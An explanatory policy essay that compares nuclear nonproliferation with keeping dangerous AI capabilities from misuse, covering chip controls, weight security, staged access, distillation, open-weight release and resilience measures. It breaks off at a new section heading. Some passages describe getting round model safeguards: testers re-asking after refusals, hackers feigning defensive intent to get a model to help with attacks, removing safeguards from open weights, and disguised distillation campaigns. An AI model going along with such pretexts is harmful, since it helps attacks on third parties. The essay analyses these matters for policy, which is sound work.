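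Wein and colleagues show how much the cost of detection can depend on the smugglers' ability. They calculated what it would cost to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a plutonium weapon if foreign ports measured neutrons for longer. If a less careful smuggler uses less than about 25 cm of lithium hydride shielding around the weapon, the cost is $640 million a year. With more shielding, it rises to about $9 billion, roughly 14 times as much, because officers have to rely on imaging and manual searches.

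Longer measurements do not bring the same benefit for the modeled uranium weapon. Even unshielded, it emits fewer neutrons than the plutonium weapon does behind 25 cm of lithium hydride. Levi's point is therefore weaker for HEU.

A group may also give up if it expects to fail. According to Potter, several analysts have found that many terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, choose their tactics cautiously. Their members may be willing to die, but not in a futile operation. The Congressional Research Service describes failure as one of the few consequences terrorists would find unacceptable.

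Bunn and Levi draw opposite lessons from the drug trade. Bunn cites the thousands of tons of illegal drugs that enter the United States as evidence that borders are porous. Levi cites a 2004 American estimate that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 per cent chance of arriving. Traffickers who send many loads can absorb such losses, but a group with only enough uranium for one bomb might not accept a 30 to 65 per cent chance of losing it.

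Deterrence adds to the value of a layer because the number of attacks depends on how many groups try as well as how often they succeed. In the two-layer example, a ten-point improvement at the border reduces successful plots from 16 to 14 in every hundred. If the improvement also persuaded ten of the hundred groups not to try, the number would fall to 12.6.

Better site security can also deter groups, as Bunn's model assumes, and it does so before they have any material. Nobody has measured which kind of defence discourages more plots, since abandoned plots leave little evidence. In the judgement of Wein and colleagues, an 80 per cent chance of detection would probably be enough to deter a group.

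### When the two approaches compete and when they help each other

Stronger source security leaves fewer plots for interdiction to stop. If source security stops half of all plots, raising the interception rate at the border by ten percentage points prevents five more successful plots in every hundred attempted. If source security stops 98 per cent, the same improvement prevents only one in every five hundred. Border detectors are therefore most useful near countries with poorly guarded material, especially where the owner refuses outside help.

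Good site security may also leave smugglers who are harder to catch on average. Suppose that 80 of every hundred groups are careless and 20 are skilled. Guards stop 90 per cent of the careless groups and 40 per cent of the skilled ones, which leaves 8 careless groups and 12 skilled ones. If border checks catch 40 per cent of careless groups and 5 per cent of skilled ones, they would have caught 33 per cent of the original hundred. They catch only 19 per cent of the 20 that remain. A government that tested its detectors against ordinary smugglers would therefore overestimate the detectors' value.

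Source security and interdiction make each other more effective in some ways. A site that notices a theft can trigger extra searches while the thief is still nearby. Strong site security may also push a group seeking nuclear material towards the black market, where undercover officers can pose as sellers. In turn, thieves have less reason to steal if they fear that any buyer may be a police officer.

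Seizures can also reveal poorly secured sites whose owners had not noticed a theft. If investigators can trace the seized uranium to a building, its managers can look for the insider responsible and correct the site's nuclear material records. Interdiction can therefore improve security at the source, a benefit that a count of arrests would miss.

Interdiction matters most when there is no security at the source. The Congressional Research Service notes that if someone gave terrorists a finished bomb with instructions, detection would become the main defence. But Levi expects states to be better than terrorists at evading detectors, and Bunn would not count on detectors on North Korea's border with China to reduce the risk of a transfer by more than a few per cent. Both look to the threat of retaliation to deter states from making such transfers.

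## Controlling AI at its source: chips, model weights and access

Some writers on AI policy argue for controlling dangerous AI models much as Bunn argues for guarding uranium. Only a few companies can produce the most capable models, so governments know where to look for them, but once a copy gets out, it could be on any computer in the world. These writers worry that a model could help an unskilled group break into a power grid's computers or make a pathogen.

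Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to process huge amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting billions of numbers called weights. The finished weights are the model, and anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Some developers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell customers the model's answers. Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

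This process offers three places to apply controls.

| Control point | What the controls restrict | Who applies them | How control leaks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The hardware for training a leading model | Chip companies and the governments that license exports | Smuggling, resale, renting chips abroad |
| Weights | The finished model | The developer | Theft by hackers or staff, publication |
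| Use | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | The developer, sometimes under government orders | Tricks that defeat safeguards, resold accounts, training a rival model on the answers |

### Treating chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, develops the nuclear comparison in detail. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rival great powers to deter one another, so their nonproliferation proposals are aimed mainly at terrorists and small hostile states. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

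Researchers who compare AI chips to fissile material argue that both take a difficult industrial process to make and that quantity matters for both. The amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and the amount of computing largely determines a model's capability. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Algorithms and data also matter, but they are information, while chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

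Under this scheme, a company selling high-end chips would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Owners who declared chips obsolete would have to let officials verify the disposal. Tracking individual chips resembles the way nuclear sites count sealed fuel elements, and it avoids the measurement errors that make uranium powder hard to track.

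The chips could also help to show where they are. A chip would exchange signals with computers in known places, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each one. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be within 300 km of the computer that contacted it. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, so a chip in the wrong country could shut itself down. They acknowledge that such features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

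The supply of chips is concentrated enough to make controls plausible. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. In April 2026, an investigation by the House Select Committee on China found that China still could not make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wanted (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026).

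The same investigation shows why control is incomplete. The House Select Committee on China blamed gaps in both policy and enforcement, and noted that China depends on foreign cloud computing. Developers can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. Limited access to chips also hasn't kept Chinese developers far behind. According to The News, a US congressional advisory body believes China's open sharing of models lets it "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

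Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard its own chips, much as Russia accepted American help securing its uranium through Cooperative Threat Reduction. That precedent is discouraging because Russia cooperated while it was short of money and ended most of the work when relations broke down. China is also the main target of American chip controls, so it has less reason to see them as a shared safety measure.

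Even perfect chip controls would miss a group that already had a trained model. A bomb maker needs fresh fissile material for every bomb, but someone who downloads a model's weights benefits from all the computing that went into training it. A few smuggled chips matter much less than a few kilograms of stolen uranium, because leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips. But a few may be enough to run a model that someone else has trained.

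### Guarding the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues compare protecting weights to protecting secret weapon designs. Stolen weights are more dangerous in one respect, because they work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable computers, whereas a bomb design is useless to a group without uranium or plutonium. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The best-known scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute. It sets out five levels, according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

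1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders
4. Routine operations by the most capable state agencies
5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations

RAND thought that no developer could reach the fifth level at the time.

Developers have since described some of their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced more than 100 security controls to protect a new model, mainly from sophisticated attackers outside governments. Two people had to approve access to the weights, much like the two-person rule at a nuclear vault. The company also limited how fast data could leave its systems. Outsiders can seldom check these descriptions, partly because publishing the details of a defence would help attackers.

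The limit on outgoing data makes theft take longer, as a barrier does in a storage site. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that one recent Chinese model has 320 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, they fill 640 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in less than nine minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer capped the flow at 10 megabits per second, copying them would take about six days, giving staff a chance to notice. A thief who first compressed the file to a quarter of its size would still need a day and a half. The cap would not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

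Insiders may also have motives that nuclear thieves seldom have. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about employees who believe that everyone should have access to powerful models, or that AI systems themselves should be free. Such an employee could post the weights online without needing a buyer.

They do not think companies should try to keep out the most capable states. They write that more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Excluding them would drive away talent, and the full set of precautions could take years to put in place. They consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than public release, because terrorists are more likely than a superpower to use a model to make a bioweapon. This ranking is reasonable only if the state that steals a model keeps it secret. If the stolen model, or one that the state's developers built with its help,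 later appeared as a free download, terrorists would get it anyway.

### Staged access and Project Glasswing

A developer that keeps its weights private can still choose who uses the model and for what. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, check customers' identities and ban those who misuse their accounts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues want a verified virologist to get help that an anonymous new customer would not. In staged access, the developer starts with a small group of trusted users and admits others later.

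Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The company's paper *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could find complex software flaws, turn them into attack tools and combine those tools into a complete attack. That ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release the model to everyone.

Instead, Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. Partners send requests to the model through Anthropic or a cloud company, so they can use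 it without holding the weights.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

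Two hundred organisations are a small share of those at risk. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would eventually need the most advanced tools, and each new user could be the source of a leak. On 2 June it wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. Within ten days it was selling Fable 5, a model of similar ability with safeguards that block or limit risky uses.

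That two-tier arrangement has continued with Mythos 5.2, for vetted security teams and life scientists, and Fable 5.2, for everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. A thief who took the weights would escape the monitoring and the account checks, so staged access depends on keeping the weights secure.

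People can also gain unauthorized access to a model without stealing its weights. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which makes this an insider case in nuclear terms. The group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about Anthropic's practices. It had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but it still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating.

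A company that hosts an AI model can withdraw it completely. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it disabled both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials were apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The company replied that the example it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It admitted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

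The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, after what Fortune (2026) describes as two weeks of work between the company and the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process. Its objection matters for any policy of control at the source, because the power to cut off a terrorist's access can also be used against legitimate users such as hospitals.

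### Distillation

A rival can learn from a model without stealing its weights. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defines distillation as prompting one model to generate training data for another. A developer might ask a leading model to solve a million programming problems, keep the best solutions and train its own model to produce similar ones. Researchers have many legitimate uses for the method, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

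A distillation campaign can look like ordinary use. Toner cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic can recognise the campaign only by linking the accounts to one another.

Three US agencies made broader accusations in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used grey-market resellers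 known as "transfer stations" to hide their identities and locations. When one route closed, their software switched to another.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but some of the supporting detail is doubtful. The advisory states that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 was public by early 2025. The advisory may conflate several versions of DeepSeek's models. The general charge is more credible because the three leading American developers have each reported such campaigns, although they have a commercial interest in stopping them.

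How much a rival gains from distillation is less certain. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, expected the abilities of distilled models to be less durable as detection methods improve. The agencies advise developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful.

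Limiting a model to vetted users should make it harder to distil, because a rival can learn only from answers it can obtain. But safeguards on a public model may not stop rivals from copying its dangerous skills. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. A rival could therefore improve its own model's hacking ability by training it on a public model's answers to harmless programming tasks. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

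### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all control over its use. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The institute also describes benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Criminals also benefit from having a model that nobody can switch off.

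While the American order kept Fable 5 offline, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). They were well short of Mythos Preview's, but no government could recall the published weights.

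GLM-5.2 was also cheap to use. AISI tested it on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. One long run cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Safeguards were little obstacle in AISI's tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round the refusals by asking again. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers got GLM-5.2 to cooperate by claiming to be protecting their own company. A hacker who runs GLM-5.2 on a private computer needs no account, so they can't be banned the way OpenAI could ban a customer it caught doing the same with ChatGPT.

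Z.ai briefly staged access to its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use it at first. In Z.ai's own tests, the model did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but worse than both at developing attacks. The company published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with its partners. That may be enough time to discover a serious danger, but not to fix thousands of vulnerable systems.

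By September the most capable open models had come much closer to Mythos Preview. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committees' chairmen add that someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could remove the model's safeguards. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards institute NIST also rated the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

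The chairmen also describe a possible consequence, the hacking of several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use such models, although the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

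Open models are hard to trace even when their users have nothing to hide. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool have adopted Chinese models. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which the United States is paying billions to remove, and point out that a radio on a mast is much easier to find than a model inside a product.

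Their main concern is American dependence on Chinese technology, which is a different problem from terrorism. They complain that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative, and their first group of recommendations is about building one. An open-weight American model would make companies less dependent on China, but it would not keep dangerous capabilities from criminals.

### Comparing uranium, chips and weights

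| Property | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Requires an enrichment plant | Requires some of the world's most complex factories | Requires only copying a file |
| After a theft | Stock is missing | Stock is missing | The owner still has the original |
| Repeated use | A bomb consumes it | Chips last for years but become outdated | One copy can run indefinitely |
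| Recovery | Police can seize it | Police can seize chips, and makers might disable them remotely | Seizing one copy leaves all the others |

Chips resemble uranium fairly closely, but model weights do not, because a thief can steal them by copying them. A nuclear site can discover that uranium is missing by taking a good inventory. After a theft of weights, an AI developer would find every weight still on its servers and would have to look for signs of the copying in its access and network records.

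Police also have less to search for with a copied model than with HEU. HEU is hard to detect at a border, but it emits some radiation, it is unusually dense and someone has to carry it. A copied model has no such physical signature and can cross the world in minutes. A large transfer is conspicuous while it is leaving a closely watched server, but once the file is outside, encryption makes it look like any other data.

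In the two-layer formula given earlier, *s* is the share of plots stopped at the source and *b* is the share of the rest stopped in transit. For stolen weights, *b* is therefore close to zero, so a plot's chance of success is about 1 − *s*. Before a model's weights are released, the case for source control is even stronger for AI than for uranium, because hardly anything behind the first layer can recover the file. After release, source control can do nothing about that model, because anyone can download the weights, including every group that the developer's security had kept out. Stealing uranium from one site, by contrast, leaves the rest of the world's stock in place, and guarding that stock is as useful as before.

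The number of developers also matters more than the number of uranium stores, because one leaked model can supply every group that wants it, while a single theft of uranium might supply a few bombs. Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies have equally dangerous models, and that each has a 10 per cent chance a year of a theft that ends with the weights online. The chance of at least one such leak in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If one company halves its own risk, the total falls only to 38 per cent. If another publishes its weights, the capability is certain to be online, and the other four companies' security no longer keeps it from anyone.

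Another difference is that governments nearly always want to keep their fissile material, while several AI developers give their weights away as part of their business. The House chairmen regard this as deliberate Chinese policy. Security measures can help prevent the theft of a model, but they don't stop its developer from releasing it.

### Horowitz and Kahn's objections

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, give three reasons for thinking the nuclear comparison is misleading enough to produce bad policy.

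They first argue that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, so tight restrictions on uranium have little effect on most people, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. AI might help a country make weapons of mass destruction, but so might training more physicists, and governments do not regulate physics degrees like weapons.

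One answer is to restrict only particular capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists, which would leave most models unaffected. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms, so a company can use Fable 5.2 for its accounts without getting help with cyberattacks. This approach works well for models that stay on a developer's servers, but less well for published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Developers also cannot easily leave out the ability to hack when it comes from the same skills as ordinary programming.

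Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. An export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones to China, Chinese companies will probably learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number needed.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that chips are physical, scarce and hard to make, and the House investigation in 2026 found that China still could not produce enough good ones. Chip controls could also keep some rogue groups from training a leading model without lasting forever or stopping every shipment. But Horowitz and Kahn warned in 2025 that controlling the leading companies and their hardware would achieve much less if open models were good enough for most purposes, including illegal ones. GLM-5.2 and its successors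 have brought that situation closer, at least for hacking.

Their last objection is that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs compared with other models. Losing control of last year's model may therefore matter much less than losing a bomb's worth of uranium.

This is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A model that could guide a novice through making a deadly virus would remain dangerous after better models appeared, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. The nuclear comparison fits this case fairly well, and a permanent ban on release makes sense. An old hacking model, by contrast, loses some of its power as defenders fix the flaws it can find, so the harm from releasing it depends partly on how many they have fixed by then.

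## Defending against AI misuse after models have spread

Once anyone can download a dangerous model, governments can no longer choose who has it. They can still protect the computers it might attack and control the laboratory materials its users would need. These defences work even if no one knows which model an attacker used or how the attacker got it.

### How a software fix reaches a computer

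A software flaw is a mistake in a program that may let an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as run commands on a hospital's server. Defending against it takes four steps:

1. A defender finds the flaw, often now with the help of an AI model.
2. The finder reports it privately to the people who maintain the program.
3. The maintainers write a fix, test it and publish it.
4. Everyone who runs the program installs the fix.

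A computer is safe from that flaw if its owner completes the fourth step before an attacker tries to use it.

Any of these steps can fail. An attacker may find the flaw first, or news of it may leak before the fix is ready. The maintainers may repair only part of the problem. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed, then look for computers still running the old version.

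AI has made the early steps much faster. According to Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

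Installing fixes is harder to speed up because it depends on many people. Each owner has to learn that a system is affected, check that the fix will not break anything and perhaps shut the system down for a while. A small hospital may have nobody to do this. If a flaw affects 100,000 servers and owners fix 95 per cent of them within a month, 5,000 remain vulnerable, and an attacker's software can try to break into all of them.

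### How DNA screening can stop a plot

Besides instructions, a group that wants to release a pathogen needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from text. Each of these gives the authorities a chance to stop the plot, whether the instructions came from a stolen model, an open model or a textbook.

Synthetic DNA is one such material. Companies make it to order from a sequence the customer sends. A company that screens orders compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches one of them, an expert can ask what the DNA is for and refuse the order.

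Screening DNA orders fails if a group finds a supplier that does not screen, has its own machine for making DNA, or gets the organism from nature or a laboratory collection. Checking orders against known threats may also miss a new design. Just as smugglers can choose the least guarded route, the group can look for the supplier with the weakest screening, so extending screening to every supplier may help more than improving it at the best ones.

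Other controls can cover some of these gaps. Governments can track dangerous materials and equipment, and trusted experts can look for weaknesses in the controls by trying to make a dangerous compound with AI's help. If a pathogen gets out, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and rapid vaccine production can limit the harm.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are leading advocates of downstream defence. They argued for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and extended the argument in a 2026 essay for the same institute. Their goal is resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

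They first argue that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. Someone planning a phishing attack, in which a fake message tricks a person into revealing a password, might ask for a persuasive email, and so might a marketing department. A developer who allows such requests helps the attacker, but blocking them would take a useful tool from honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the fake message whoever wrote it.

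In their view, restricting access to the model is brittle because it relies on a single point of control. A leak or a cheaper way to train models could undo it at once, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defenses. Concentration also creates weaknesses, because if many products depend on the same few models, one flaw affects them all.

In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. Progress in AI hacking ability that year roughly fits their estimate. Anthropic gave selected defenders its Mythos Preview model in April, and by September open models had come much closer to matching it.

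Kapoor and Narayanan also warn about state power. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but stopping the spread of a capability would mean restricting open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones. Governments would need continuing authority over which models companies could release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such restrictions to say where they would stop, for example whether they would restrict researchers from moving between countries. Nuclear controls were also burdensome, but they depended on a physical bottleneck and did not need rebuilding every few years.

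One precedent for restricting AI models is the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations reversed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas an AI model used for hacking can harm people who have never used it.

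A closer precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. They still became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access than attackers to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan hope that AI will follow the same course, but they expect a rough transition. They recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

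### Slow repairs, weak institutions and harms without a fix

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is hard to build, partly because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and protecting them takes money and cooperation from many organisations. They write that the American government is bad at this kind of work. Restricting a few AI companies is much simpler. If a government cannot even fund hospital security, resilience may fail. They reply that access controls will eventually fail anyway, so governments cannot avoid the harder job.

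A second objection concerns who gains more from AI. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting the technology would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a less hopeful view from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as access to a server, and can keep trying until it does. A defender often has no such signal and works on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each change.

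Chismon's argument is compatible with the point about fuzzers, because defenders may find flaws faster than attackers and still be slower to act on them. He thinks AI is not yet reliable enough to defend networks by itself, and that organisations should keep improving their security by traditional means while researchers work on autonomous defence.

Some harms may have no adequate defence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. An AI system could contribute to this risk without acting on its own, by making it easier for people who already want to produce a pathogen to design and make one. Vaccines take time to develop and distribute. The reply grants that Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusions about resilience may still hold despite its criticisms.

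Kapoor and Narayanan respond that the defences against existing bioterrorism also work when the terrorists use AI. They are right that the same kinds of defence apply, but those defences would have to be stronger if AI made more groups capable of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a decade could attempt an attack and that screening and other controls stop 90 per cent of them, so one succeeds. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 100, ten succeed against the same controls. To keep the number at one, the controls would have to stop 99 per cent.

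### Using access limits to buy time

Access limits can also give defenders a head start. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a "crucial complement" to changing what AI systems can do. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner developed the idea of a head start in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), where she calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

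Toner argues that the best model at any time is very expensive to train, but matching its abilities quickly becomes cheaper. Controls on large computing clusters may therefore limit who can build the next leading model, but they cannot keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of reach for long. She asks readers to imagine that each advance in bomb design reduced the uranium required. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

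She supports lengthening the buffer by having developers delay the release of open versions and test for dangerous abilities early enough to warn defenders. For example, a trial might measure how much a model helps people with tasks involved in making a biological weapon. In the meantime, governments and companies should secure infrastructure and tighten DNA screening. She mentions the screening rules in President Biden's AI executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

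How much early access helps defenders depends on how quickly they use it. Suppose a developer builds a model that can find flaws in software used by 1,000 hospitals. It gives the software's makers immediate access, and an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later. If every hospital has the fixes within four months, they finish at least two months before the open model appears. If the work takes twelve months, some hospitals remain exposed for up to six months after it appears.

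The delay helps even in the slower case. If hospitals install the fixes at a steady rate over the twelve months, 500 of the 1,000 are safe when the open model arrives. The other 500 stay exposed for three months on average, or 1,500 hospital-months in total. With no delay, all 1,000 would be exposed for six months on average, or 6,000 hospital-months.

| Delay before the open model appears | Time for all hospitals to install fixes | Total exposure (hospital-months) |
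|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6,000 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 1,500 |
| 6 months | 8 months | 250 |
| 10 months | 12 months | about 170 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 0 |

Adding four months to the delay reduces exposure slightly more than making installation four months faster. But faster installation would also help against later flaws, whereas developers would have to arrange a new delay for each model. The totals also overstate the benefit of the delay, because 500 vulnerable hospitals may be as useful as 1,000 to a criminal who wants any victim.

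A delay helps only if defenders act during it and can use the restricted model to find the flaws. Toner also admits that the delay may be too short. Researchers might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking, or several new threats might arrive at once. She still prefers to use the time available, because indefinite restrictions would be invasive and ineffective.

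Toner is closer to Kapoor and Narayanan than supporters of access limits might infer from her essay's title. All three accept that short-term restrictions might help and that testing before release could give defenders time. The remaining disagreement is mostly with people who want permanent controls. The case for such controls is strongest for abilities that no realistic buffer would be long enough to make safe, such as designing a highly lethal pathogen.

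### The PHP emergency of October 2026

By one estimate, 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026), security researchers found two critical flaws in it with the help of OpenAI and Google models. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. The researchers reported them privately, as the first two steps above require.

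Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, reports that someone then published a working attack program for the flaws online before the maintainers released fixes on 21 October. Security agencies told owners to install the fixes immediately or take their systems offline. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies also saw early attempts.

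The final step was slow even for owners who wanted to act. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

The result was less severe than many had feared. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Quick repairs, sites going offline, or attackers preferring to remain unnoticed may explain this. On 19 November, the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws. One of the new fixes completed a partial repair from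 October, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The episode supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI can help defenders find flaws first. It also supports their critics, because finding the flaws first did not guarantee that owners could install the fixes before attacks began. Delaying the release of hacking models for longer would have done little about the leak. Tighter secrecy before the fix and better records of the software each organisation runs were more useful remedies in this case.

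### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

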